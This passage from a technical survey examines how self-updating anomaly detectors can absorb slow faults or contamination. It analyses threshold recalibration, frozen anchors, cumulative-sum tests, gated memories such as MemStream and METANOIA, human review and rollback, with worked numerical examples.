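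Suppose the detector pools the prototypes from every environment so far. Adding prototypes can't lower an image's highest similarity to a prototype, so with a fixed threshold, the detector will always accept an image it has accepted once. Sekeh and Wisell count images from past environments as out-of-distribution, so the share of them that the detector wrongly accepts can never fall.

They also derive a minimum for that share. Let m be the average similarity between a past environment's images and their best-matching prototypes from that environment, and let t be the threshold. No similarity exceeds 1. If a share F of the images reaches the threshold, the average is therefore at most F + (1 − F)t, which gives

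F ≥ (m − t)/(1 − t)

With m = 0.8 and t = 0.6, the detector accepts at least half of the past environment's images. The better the model learned that environment, the higher m is and the more of its images the detector accepts. This minimum is less informative before further training, because models of this type often place images and texts far apart at that stage. With m = 0.3 and t = 0.25, the minimum share is only about 7 per cent.

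A higher threshold would reject more past images but also more current ones. It can't separate the two groups if past images match the pool better than current images do. If the past images' average similarity to the pool is higher by g, and the variances of the two groups' similarities add up to v, the AUROC is at most v/(v + g²). With g = 0.1 and v = 0.005, this upper bound is one third, which is worse than chance.

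The first part of the argument applies directly to a novelty detector that stores normal examples and never deletes any, like the face matchers that used the nearest stored image. At a fixed threshold, its accepted region never shrinks, so if it absorbed a fault, it would still accept that fault after the machine had been repaired. Deleting old examples, lowering the distance threshold or retraining the encoder can reverse this. The proof assumes a fixed encoder, but the training procedure that Sekeh and Wisell propose changes the encoder in every environment.

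Pooling has this effect even if a person checks every addition, so the theorem doesn't involve feedback. Sekeh and Wisell report no experiments, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. Whether it is a problem depends on why the environment changed. A detector for a water supply should still accept last winter's demand when winter returns, but a detector on a pump that has moved to a lower safe pressure should start flagging the old pressure.

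## Can unlabelled data tell honest drift from contamination?

Harmless drift and contamination can produce identical unlabelled data, in which case a detector without labels has to treat them alike. Balachandran proves this for detectors that reset their threshold from recent scores, and calculates how many detections they lose as a result.

Suppose a detector may flag at most 10 per cent of normal inputs. It starts with a threshold that 10 per cent of its trusted normal examples score above. Scores above this threshold form the tail. The detector then receives 1,000 unlabelled inputs, and 145 of them score in the tail.

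Contamination and drift could explain the 145 inputs in the tail equally well. If the data are contaminated, 950 of the 1,000 inputs may be normal and unchanged, with 95 of them scoring in the tail. The other 50 would be outliers whose scores follow the same distribution as those of normal inputs in the tail. If the data have drifted, all 1,000 inputs may be normal, with normal data having moved towards their own tail so that 145 now score there.

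The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a rule without labels will choose the same threshold. If normal data have drifted, the rule can flag at most 100 of the 145 without exceeding the 10 per cent limit. It therefore also flags at most 100 if the cause is contamination. Because the outliers are mixed evenly through the tail, it then catches at most 100/145 of them on average, or about 69 per cent.

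| Rule | If normal data drifted | If outliers arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 145 false alarms (14.5%) | 95 false alarms (10%), all 50 outliers caught |
| Flag only the top 100 | 100 false alarms (10%) | about 66 false alarms (6.9%), about 34 outliers caught |

An operator with labels could keep the old threshold in the contamination case and raise it in the drift case.

In general, let a be the permitted false positive rate and q the share of contamination. The tail then holds a share q + a(1 − q) of the inputs, and the rule may flag a share a, so it catches at most this share of the outliers:

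a/(q + a(1 − q))

| Contamination | Ceiling at a = 10% | Ceiling at a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |

As contamination approaches 100 per cent, the ceiling falls to a. The detector then flags outliers no more often than it is allowed to flag normal inputs, which means it has absorbed the outliers.

Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because it only estimates more precisely a distribution that both explanations predict. Examining whole inputs instead of scores doesn't help either if the outliers match normal inputs from the tail on every recorded feature.

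### Older versions of the argument

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, studied how to decide between two distributions when the data may follow neither exactly. The usual test multiplies together the ratios of each observation's probabilities under the two distributions, so a single bad observation can outweigh all the others. Huber kept each ratio within fixed limits and showed that the resulting test is the most robust in the worst case.

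Even this test is no use if the permitted deviations are large enough for the two hypotheses to overlap. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, point out that no useful test exists in that case. Suppose one coin lands heads 50 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, but either figure may be off by 10 points. Both coins could then land heads 60 per cent of the time, and no number of tosses would distinguish them. Drift and contamination overlap in the same way in the example of the 1,000 inputs.

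Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that unlabelled data can be very useful when normal data have not drifted. They assume a trusted sample of normal data and an unlabelled sample whose normal part follows the same distribution. Let f(x) be the density of normal data, g(x) that of abnormal data and m(x) that of the unlabelled mixture. Then

m(x)/f(x) = (1 − q) + q × g(x)/f(x)

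Ranking inputs by m(x)/f(x) therefore gives the same order as the ideal Neyman–Pearson ratio g(x)/f(x), and a designer can estimate m(x)/f(x) without labelled anomalies. The method can also find faults in the middle of the normal range. If 10 per cent of a pump's trusted readings lie between 60 and 61 degrees but 30 per cent of its new readings do, the excess suggests a fault, although no single reading is unusual.

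The excess could also come from drift. Blanchard and colleagues note that testing for novelties in this way is equivalent to testing whether the two samples come from the same distribution. Of the 1,000 inputs in the example, 855 score below the threshold, whereas 90 per cent of unchanged normal data would. At most 855/0.9 = 950 inputs can therefore be normal, and the method would give an outlier share of at least 5 per cent. That is correct if outliers arrived, but if the normal data drifted instead, the true share is zero.

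Even without drift, unlabelled data only give a lower limit on contamination, since some inputs that look normal may be outliers. This limit can make an operator confident that a stream contains outliers. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for continuous data, no method can give a useful upper limit that holds for every distribution, so the operator can never be confident that the stream is free of outliers.

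### Outliers that are easier to catch

The 69 per cent ceiling applies to outliers that resemble the tail of the normal data. If the 50 outliers all scored higher than any normal input, a rule that flags the top 100 would catch them all. But if there were 200 such outliers, a rule that had to allow for any possible drift could still flag only 100 inputs, and would miss at least half of the outliers.

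Knowing how far normal data can drift also helps. Suppose harmless changes never put more than 12 per cent of normal readings in the tail. If 145 of the 1,000 inputs score there, at least about 28 must be outliers, because the other 972 would put at most about 117 in the tail.

### Correcting the threshold for contamination

Balachandran also proposes a way to reset the threshold without labels when the stream may contain outliers. It uses a window of recent inputs and a frozen store of old normal scores:

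1. For each input in the window, the method finds the share of stored scores that are at least as high.
2. It counts the inputs for which this share is above one half. If nothing has changed, half of the inputs should qualify. Outliers seldom score that low, so a shortfall suggests contamination. In the example, 475 inputs qualify instead of 500, and the estimated contamination is 1 − 475/500 = 5 per cent.
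3. It adds a margin for sampling error, which gives a cautious estimate q̂.
4. It sets the threshold so that a share a(1 − q̂) of the window exceeds it, less a second margin for sampling error.

Without the margins, the method would flag 9.5 per cent of the window, or 95 inputs. Even if all 95 were normal, they would be only 10 per cent of the 950 normal inputs. The false positive rate therefore stays within its limit whatever the outliers look like, as long as the contamination estimate isn't too low. The method would catch 95/145, or 66 per cent, of the outliers, just below the ceiling.

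The margins reduce detection far more. With 1,000 inputs, the margins needed for 95 per cent confidence cut the number of flags from 95 to about 42, and the method catches only 29 per cent of the outliers. A window of 10,000 inputs would raise this to 54 per cent, but the model would follow drift more slowly.

Balachandran tested the method on the same 96 settings as the memory banks. A frozen threshold, set once on training data for a nominal false positive rate of 10 per cent, flagged 19.4 per cent of normal inputs. In the 1,695 runs where drift had clearly harmed the frozen threshold and contamination was at most 10 per cent, the recalibrated threshold flagged 4.2 per cent of normal inputs on average and never more than 7.5 per cent. It kept a median of 66.5 per cent of the detections that a threshold set with labels would make, and 63 per cent when Balachandran repeated the tests with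 new random seeds.

The result is close to the 69 per cent ceiling, but this is partly a coincidence, because the outliers in the tests didn't imitate the tail and the median combines three contamination rates. At 5 per cent contamination the median was about 75 per cent, against a ceiling of 69, and at 10 per cent it was about 54, against a ceiling of 53.

The method was also more conservative than necessary. Dropping the first margin raised the false positive rate to only 4.5 per cent and the share of detections kept to only 70.7 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the second margin, from outliers that use up the permitted flags, and from drift that the method misclassifies as contamination. These tests also simulated drift as a fixed difference between training and test data, so they didn't measure how well the method follows normal data that keep changing.

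### The assumption behind the estimate

The contamination estimate can be too low if some outliers score in the lower half of the old normal range, because the method counts them as normal. Upward drift makes the estimate too high. The guarantee holds only if drift affects the estimate at least as much as these hidden outliers do, but the data show only the combined effect. In the example, the count of 475 could also come from 900 unchanged normal inputs and 100 outliers, 25 of which score in the lower half. The method would still estimate 5 per cent contamination when the true figure is 10 per cent.

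Underestimating the share of outliers does little harm when outliers are rare. Ignoring sampling error, the false positive rate is at most a/(1 − q) even if the estimate is zero, where a is the intended limit on that rate and q is the true share of outliers. With a limit of 10 per cent, this maximum is 11.1 per cent when 10 per cent of the inputs are outliers, but 20 per cent when half are.

The assumption holds by the preprint's own definitions in the example where the outliers imitate the tail, although Balachandran writes that it fails there. All of those outliers score in the top tenth, so none is in the lower half. Meeting the assumption protects the false positive rate but doesn't recover the missed outliers.

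The operator can avoid the assumption by choosing a maximum contamination rate in advance. With a maximum of 10 per cent, the method would flag 9 per cent of the window, less the margin. But Blanchard and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't supply the maximum, so the operator has to get it from another source.

The guarantee also assumes that the inputs in a window are independent, which isn't true when outliers arrive in bursts. In 840 runs with bursts, the false positive rate still stayed within the limit. A guarantee that covered the worst case, with bursts of 100 inputs in a window of 4,000, would need a margin of about 0.4. That is larger than the fraction the detector may flag, 0.1, so the detector would flag nothing.

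### A test on faked speech

Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, tested two simpler ways of resetting a threshold without labels. Their detector learns only from genuine speech and flags synthetic recordings, with a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent. The first rule flags the top 1 per cent of recent scores. The second measures how many median absolute deviations (MADs) the original threshold lay above the median of clean scores, then sets the new threshold the same number of MADs above the median of recent scores. The table shows the share of synthetic recordings each rule caught, with the ceiling from Balachandran's formula for comparison.

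| Fakes in the stream | Top 1% of scores | Median and MAD | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 66.7% | – |
| 1% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 50% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 62.3% | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 57.1% | 9% |
| 25% | 3.6% | 34.9% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2% |

The first rule comes close to the ceiling mainly because it flags so few recordings. When a tenth of the recordings are fake, the top 1 per cent of scores can include at most a tenth of the fakes.

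The second rule does far better than the ceiling because it relies on the assumption that drift doesn't change the spread of genuine speech scores relative to their median and MAD. At 5 per cent contamination, it flagged about 3.8 per cent of all recordings. If the same scores had come entirely from drifted genuine speech, every flag would have been a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate would have been nearly four times the permitted rate.

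### What labels add

In the example of the 1,000 inputs, a few labels can show whether outliers arrived or normal data drifted. If outliers arrived, they make up 50 of the 145 inputs in the tail, so checking ten of the 145 at random would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding no outliers. If normal data drifted, all ten would be normal. A fresh sample of inputs known to be normal would also distinguish the two cases, by showing whether 10 or 14.5 per cent of normal data now score in the tail, but this would take several hundred inputs. Real streams may contain both drift and outliers, and estimating how much of each takes more labels.

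Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, used labels to clean the data that set the threshold. They proved that when outliers tend to score higher than normal inputs, contamination lowers the false positive rate below its limit and reduces detections. Deleting the highest-scoring inputs without checking them also removes some normal ones, and the resulting threshold causes too many false positives. Bashari and colleagues therefore label a small number of the highest-scoring inputs, for instance 50, and delete only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this recovered detections while keeping the false positive rate within its limit, but they assumed that normal data had not drifted.

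Labels can't make up for a poor score if they are used only to set the threshold. Niekurzak and colleagues also tested their detector on recordings from other sources that had passed through different audio compression. The frozen threshold caught 74.8 per cent of the fakes but flagged 20.2 per cent of the genuine speech. Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to about 1 per cent, but the detector then caught only about 1.5 per cent of the fakes, even when the researchers used labels to choose the threshold. Too many genuine recordings now scored higher than the fakes. Niekurzak and colleagues conclude that the model of genuine speech has to change as well. That raises the question of which new recordings it can safely learn from.

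## Which safeguards limit absorption, and what do they cost?

When real drift in normal data looks the same as contamination, no rule can tell which inputs are safe to learn from without labels. A designer can still limit how far the model moves, which inputs it learns from and how soon an update takes effect. Most of these limits rely on a frozen reference or on a person.

### A fixed anchor

The simplest limit is an anchor. After each update, the system compares the centre with a frozen reference and raises an alarm if the two are more than a set distance d apart. Take the earlier one-dimensional detector, with an adaptation rate of 0.01 and a radius of 3, and let the inputs rise by 0.02 per step. The detector flags none of them, because it can follow any drift up to 0.03 per step. After k steps, its centre has reached about

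0.02k − 2(1 − 0.99^k)

With d = 5, the anchor raises the alarm near step 347, when the input is at about 6.9.

If the detector can follow a drift of v per step, the alarm comes after roughly d/v + 1/h steps, or about 2,600 steps for a drift of 0.002. The test on single inputs limits how fast the model can move, and the anchor limits how far. Until the alarm, the centre stays within 5 of the reference and the detector accepts only inputs within 3 of the centre, so it cannot accept an input more than 8 from the reference. A frozen detector with a radius of 8 has the same outer limit, but it would also accept a sudden jump from 0 to 7, which the anchored detector flags.

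The anchor raises an alarm whenever the centre moves too far, whatever the cause, so someone has to approve every large but harmless drift. The ageing pump's readings drift by 0.05 a day. With h = 0.1 and d = 5, its anchor raises the first alarm after about 110 days. If an engineer inspects the pump at each alarm and makes the current centre the new reference, the alarm recurs every 100 days. If the engineer resets the reference without inspecting the pump, a fault can advance by another 5 units before the next alarm.

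An anchor also cannot stop some faults because they are too close to the normal data. The web exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested lay as little as 0.058 radii outside the ball. In the example, that distance is 0.17 units, and ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the centre fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.07. An anchor tight enough to protect against such an exploit would raise frequent false alarms.

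The anchor has to cover the threshold too, since a detector can accept more inputs by widening its radius. An autoencoder has no centre to measure, but the designer can keep a frozen copy and use it to score the inputs that the updated network accepts. If those scores keep rising, the updated network is diverging from the frozen copy.

### Adding up small deviations

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, which looks for small but lasting changes. For an upward change, it keeps a running sum S of how far each input x lies above the frozen reference c_0, less an allowance m:

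S' = max(0, S + x − c_0 − m)

The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit H. Inputs that scatter around the reference keep returning the sum to zero, while a lasting shift above m makes it grow. With m = 0.5, H = 10 and no noise in the inputs, the test raises an alarm at step 57 of the same drift, when the input has reached only 1.14. If the inputs don't drift but have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the test raises a false alarm about once in 140,000 inputs.

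Most of the difference between step 57 and step 347 comes from the settings. An anchor distance of 0.3 would raise the alarm near step 61, and noise alone would rarely move the centre that far. Both tests can therefore detect drift early if the operator is willing to review small changes. With these settings, the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm within about 100 inputs of a legitimate shift of 0.6, a fifth of the radius.

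The test has to sum deviations from the frozen reference. If it summed deviations from the moving centre, a drift slower than 0.005 per step would keep them below the allowance of 0.5, and the sum would never build up. With the frozen reference, a drift of 0.002 per step triggers the alarm at step 350.

### Judging candidates against a frozen reserve

WARDEN, the gate that Balachandran proposed for banks of supposed outliers, compares each candidate with a frozen reserve of known normal examples and never with the bank it would join. In the tests, the reserve held 1,500 examples and inputs arrived in batches of 64. For each batch, WARDEN works as follows:

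1. It scores every input with a frozen detector.
2. It calculates p = (1 + number of reserve examples that score at least as high)/1,501. A small p means that the input is unusual.
3. It converts p into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9).
4. It sorts the inputs by e and admits the top k, for the largest k at which the k-th value is at least 640/k. The 640 is the batch size divided by the permitted share of wrong admissions, 0.1.

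This gate is so strict that WARDEN adds either at least nine inputs from a batch or none. An input that scores higher than the whole reserve has p = 1/1,501 and the maximum e, about 72. Admitting only one input would require e = 640, while admitting nine requires about 71 for each. For only nine to pass, each must therefore be more unusual than every reserve example. The requirement loosens as more inputs qualify, so 17 can pass even if one reserve example scores higher than all of them. But even if all 64 passed, each would need a p of about 0.006 or less. If 1 per cent of inputs are outliers and they arrive at random, a batch will almost never contain nine that are unusual enough, so the bank grows mainly when outliers arrive in bursts.

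In 4,800 standard runs, wrongly admitted inputs never made up more than 11.1 per cent of the gated bank, but they eventually made up more than 90 per cent of the ungated one. When Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds, six runs exceeded 11.1 per cent, all with fewer than ten entries in the bank.

The clean bank didn't improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen detector's score, so its AUROC equals the frozen detector's by design. It uses the bank only for a second test, and the two tests share the permitted false positive rate of 10 per cent. In the median run, the second test caught no additional outliers. Dropping the bank and using the whole allowance for the frozen score would have raised the share of outliers caught by 11 percentage points in these experiments.

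Balachandran also simulated an attacker who moves each outlier towards its nearest example in the reserve. When the attacker moved outliers a quarter of the way, WARDEN's detection rate fell from 61.5 to 21.6 per cent, and at nine tenths of the way it was 0.4 per cent. The bank contained no wrong entries in either case, so the attacker could hide the outliers without corrupting it.

### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to a model of normal

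A bank of outliers is wrong to admit a normal input. The reserve shows how normal inputs score, so Balachandran can calculate how often one will score as unusual enough to be admitted. This works even against an attacker, because the attacker controls the outliers but not the normal inputs.

A model of normal data makes a wrong admission when it accepts an abnormal input. A reserve of normal examples doesn't show how often a fault will look normal, and an attacker can choose inputs that match the reserve exactly. The same calculation therefore gives no upper limit on how much abnormal data the model absorbs.

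A frozen gate still prevents earlier wrong updates from making later ones easier. Suppose the one-dimensional detector updates only on inputs within 3 of its original centre. If the inputs drift by 0.02 per step, updates stop after step 150, with the centre at about 1.46. The detector starts flagging inputs at step 223, whereas one that gates by its own current centre never would. The frozen gate keeps the centre within one radius of where it started, but the centre can still move that far. If the inputs stop at 3 and stay there, the centre eventually reaches 3 and the detector accepts inputs up to 6.

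The same limit applies when the normal data itself drifts. Once normal inputs have moved more than one radius from the reserve, the gate rejects them all, and the model goes out of date until someone collects a new reserve. This didn't happen in Balachandran's runs, because the reserve came from the same distribution as the normal inputs in the stream.

### MemStream's gated memory

*MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) claims that its detector resists memory poisoning. An autoencoder trained on a small sample of normal data converts each input into a list of features, and the detector scores the input by how much these features differ from those in a memory of recent normal examples. If the score is below an update threshold, the input replaces the oldest example in memory. A wrongly admitted example is therefore removed once enough new inputs have scored below the threshold.

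The score is a weighted average of the distances R_1, R_2, …, R_K to the K nearest stored examples, in order of distance:

(R_1 + γR_2 + … + γ^(K−1)R_K)/(1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1))

At γ = 0, the score depends only on the nearest stored example, while at γ = 1 all K nearest examples count equally. If an anomaly has already entered the memory, a similar new one might lie 0.1 from it and 2 from each of the two closest normal examples. With K = 3, the new anomaly scores 0.1 at γ = 0 and about 1.37 at γ = 1, so an update threshold of 1 would admit it to the memory at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1. If the memory already held three similar anomalies, γ = 1 would no longer keep the new one out, because all three of its nearest examples would be abnormal.

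To test this defence, Bhatia and colleagues planted one anomaly in the memory at the start of a test on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections. The table shows the AUROC with K = 3, alongside the result of a test without a planted anomaly on KDDCUP99, the older dataset from which NSL-KDD comes.

| γ | NSL-KDD, one planted, loose gate | NSL-KDD, one planted, stricter gate | KDDCUP99, none planted |
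|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.980 |
| 0.25 | 0.828 | 0.966 | 0.939 |
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| 1 | 0.888 | 0.965 | 0.936 |

Counting more neighbours helped with either gate, though the stricter gate helped more. A loose gate also admits anomalies from the stream, so we can't tell from its low scores how much harm the planted anomaly did. Nobody tested poisoning the memory gradually or with several similar anomalies at once.

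On KDDCUP99, each defence cancelled the benefit of updating. The detector scored 0.938 with a fixed memory and 0.980 with updates, using an update threshold of 1 and γ = 0. Setting γ to 0.25 or higher lowered the score to between 0.936 and 0.939, and setting the update threshold to 0.1 or lower reduced it to 0.938. Bhatia and colleagues set γ to 0 in their main comparison with other detectors, so their best-known results come from a version without the neighbour defence.

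A threshold of 1 worked best on KDDCUP99 but did badly on NSL-KDD, where it served as the loose gate. Bhatia and colleagues searched for a suitable threshold on each dataset. An operator without labelled anomalies can't do that search and may set a gate that admits too much or blocks all learning.

Memory size involves a similar trade-off. Bhatia and colleagues show that it should be proportional to the spread of the data divided by the speed of drift, so that the detector forgets distributions that no longer apply. On KDDCUP99, a memory of 256 examples gave an AUROC of 0.980, while one of 1,024 gave 0.811. But anyone who can get 256 consecutive inputs past the gate can replace the entire smaller memory.

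### Following suspicion through a computer's logs

A gate can use information other than the novelty score. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion detector that represents a computer's audit logs as a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections. It retrains as new logs arrive and replays stored examples to limit forgetting. An attack could enter those examples and become part of the model of normal, so the detector also tracks where data came from.

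METANOIA starts every network connection with a suspicion score of 1 and every process and file with a score of 0. When data pass from one node to another, the receiver's score becomes 0.95 times the higher of the two scores. A browser that receives data from the internet therefore has a score of 0.95, a file it writes has 0.90, and a program that runs the file has 0.86. When a process behaves unusually, METANOIA stores it for replay if its score is below 0.5. If the score is higher, METANOIA keeps the process out of the store and investigates it as a possible attack.

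Ying and colleagues tested this on six sets of logs from attack exercises organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The replay store contained no attack processes on five of the sets, and 12 among 1,504 entries on the sixth. The sixth set lacked records of processes starting other processes, so suspicion couldn't spread properly.

The test is less convincing about absorption. METANOIA judges logs in 15-minute windows. On average, 43 per cent of the windows it reported contained an attack, and it found 95 per cent of the attack windows. When Ying and colleagues switched off the suspicion rule, only 10 per cent of the reported windows contained an attack, but the detector found every attack window. The rule prevented many false alarms, but nothing suggests that the detector would have absorbed these attacks without it. The attacks took up only 0.26 to 1.6 per cent of each recording,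 so there was little time for absorption.

An attacker might also get round the rule, because suspicion falls below 0.5 after 14 transfers. Taken literally, the rule also reduces a process's own suspicion by 5 per cent each time the process reads a harmless file, so 13 such reads would lower a browser's suspicion from 0.95 to 0.49. A process kept out of the replay store can still enter training, because METANOIA updates its network on the current window's data, and Ying and colleagues don't describe removing suspicious events from those data.

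The rule also affects legitimate programs. One that communicates over the internet all day stays marked as suspicious, so METANOIA never stores its behaviour for replay and may keep raising alarms about it. Ying and colleagues added a separate filter to reduce these alarms. The approach also needs complete records of where data came from, which a pump with two sensors can't provide.

### Scoring with an older model

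Wang, Kruger and Irwin (2005), in *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*, monitor industrial processes with a PCA model that they keep refitting to recent data. If the system scores new readings with an older version of the model, a slow fault has more time to diverge from normal data before refitting starts to absorb it.

The effect is easy to calculate for the centroid. With a delay of N steps, the input moves a further vN away from the centre that judges it, so the gap tends to v/h + vN. The detector never raises an alarm if

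v ≤ hr/(1 + hN)

With h = 0.01 and r = 3, a delay of 100 steps lowers the speed limit from 0.03 to 0.015 per step. The drift of 0.02 per step, which went unflagged without the delay, now triggers a flag at step 169.

Halving the adaptation rate to 0.005 would produce the same speed limit without a delay, but the first flag would not come until step 277. The delayed detector flags sooner because its model contains no drifted data for the first 100 steps.

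The delay also slows recovery from legitimate changes. If normal inputs suddenly jump by 6, an ungated detector without a delay flags 69 of them before it accepts the new level. The version with a delay of 100 flags 169, and the one with h = 0.005 flags 139. The delayed detector also eventually accepts a fault that jumps and stays at its new level, but 100 steps later than it would without the delay. This gives the operator time to find the fault and delete its readings before the model uses them, as with the 24-hour waiting period that Kloft and Laskov proposed.

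### How much review the studies needed

People can label examples from an unlabelled stream, but the number of labels needed grows quickly. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents PLDA, an image classifier that needs a person to label every image it flags as unfamiliar. A new class counts as learned after 30 updates from labelled examples. One test stream contained 5,000 images and 50 new classes, so learning all the new classes took at least 1,500 labels.

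Using 30 examples per class instead of 50 reduced requests by about 26 per cent and accuracy by only 0.36 percentage points, averaged over three datasets. But the answers came from the datasets' own labels, so Kaymak and colleagues didn't measure how long people would take to answer or how often they would be wrong.

Other methods needed less human checking. In the method of Bashari and colleagues, a person checks about 50 of the highest-scoring inputs, and in the malware tests by Yang and colleagues, an analyst inspected 500 programs. Ying and colleagues criticise KAIROS, an earlier intrusion detector, because it can follow drift only if analysts help retrain it. Their own detector, METANOIA, needs no labels while it runs, but someone still has to investigate its alerts, more than half of which were false.

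Reviewing flagged inputs can't catch those that the detector has already absorbed. Even when new classes appeared suddenly, PLDA failed to flag roughly a fifth to a quarter of the unfamiliar images, so reviewers would not have seen them. A slow drift below the speed limit produces no flags. Reviewers therefore also need the anchor's alarms, or a random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted. If 5 per cent of the accepted inputs are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, but the same chance requires a sample of 299 if only 1 per cent are faulty.

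The reviewer must also be able to recognise a fault. A glance may be enough for a strange image, but a pump reading doesn't show its cause, so the engineer has to inspect the pump.

### Going back to a saved copy

Once a reviewer confirms that the model has absorbed a fault, the operator needs to undo the updates, because a model that merely stops updating will still treat the fault as normal. The usual remedy is rollback, which means restoring a copy of the model saved before the fault began.

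Last night's copy of the model may already be contaminated. In the drift example, the anchor raises its alarm 347 steps after the drift begins, so the operator needs a copy at least that old. If the drift is 0.002 per step, the copy has to be about 2,600 steps old. The saved copies should go back further than the longest likely alarm delay.

Restoring an old copy also removes everything the model has correctly learned since. The ageing pump's centre trails its readings by 0.5, and a restored centre trails by a further 0.05 for each day since the copy was saved. If the copy is more than 50 days old, the gap exceeds the radius and the detector flags every ordinary reading. The operator can avoid this by also storing the inputs, deleting the faulty ones and rerunning the updates on the rest. This takes storage, and somebody has to decide which inputs were faulty.

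### Which safeguard answers which route?

Each route to absorption calls for a different safeguard, and each safeguard leaves some abnormal inputs that can still get through.

| Route to absorption | Most relevant safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Drift slow enough for the model to follow | Anchor or cumulative-sum test from a frozen reference; delayed scoring gives earlier warning | Faults close to the normal data, and changes that a reviewer wrongly approves |
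| Flagged inputs that become normal by repetition | Human confirmation before the system adds a new pattern | Faults that the reviewer takes for a new normal state |
| Poisoning through a minority of the data | Limits on each source's share of the data, or robust estimates such as ANTIDOTE | Targets just outside the boundary, and attackers who supply most of the recent data |
| The detector's own mistakes | Gate that judges candidates against a frozen reserve | Abnormal inputs that resemble the reserve |
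| A few abnormal examples in a nearest-neighbour memory | Scores that average several neighbours, and deletion of old examples | Groups of at least as many similar anomalies as the score counts |
| Old versions of normal that stay in the model | Expiry of old examples, or rollback | Old faults, if they return often enough to stay in the memory |

An anchor should be the first safeguard for a centroid that follows slow drift, because it adds almost no computation and limits total movement whatever the cause. The operator can also use it to decide when to ask for labels. A frozen gate protects against more of the detector's mistakes, but the model stops learning sooner. Delayed scoring and saved copies are most useful alongside an anchor, since they give the engineer time to inspect the pump and a clean model to restore if the bearing is worn.
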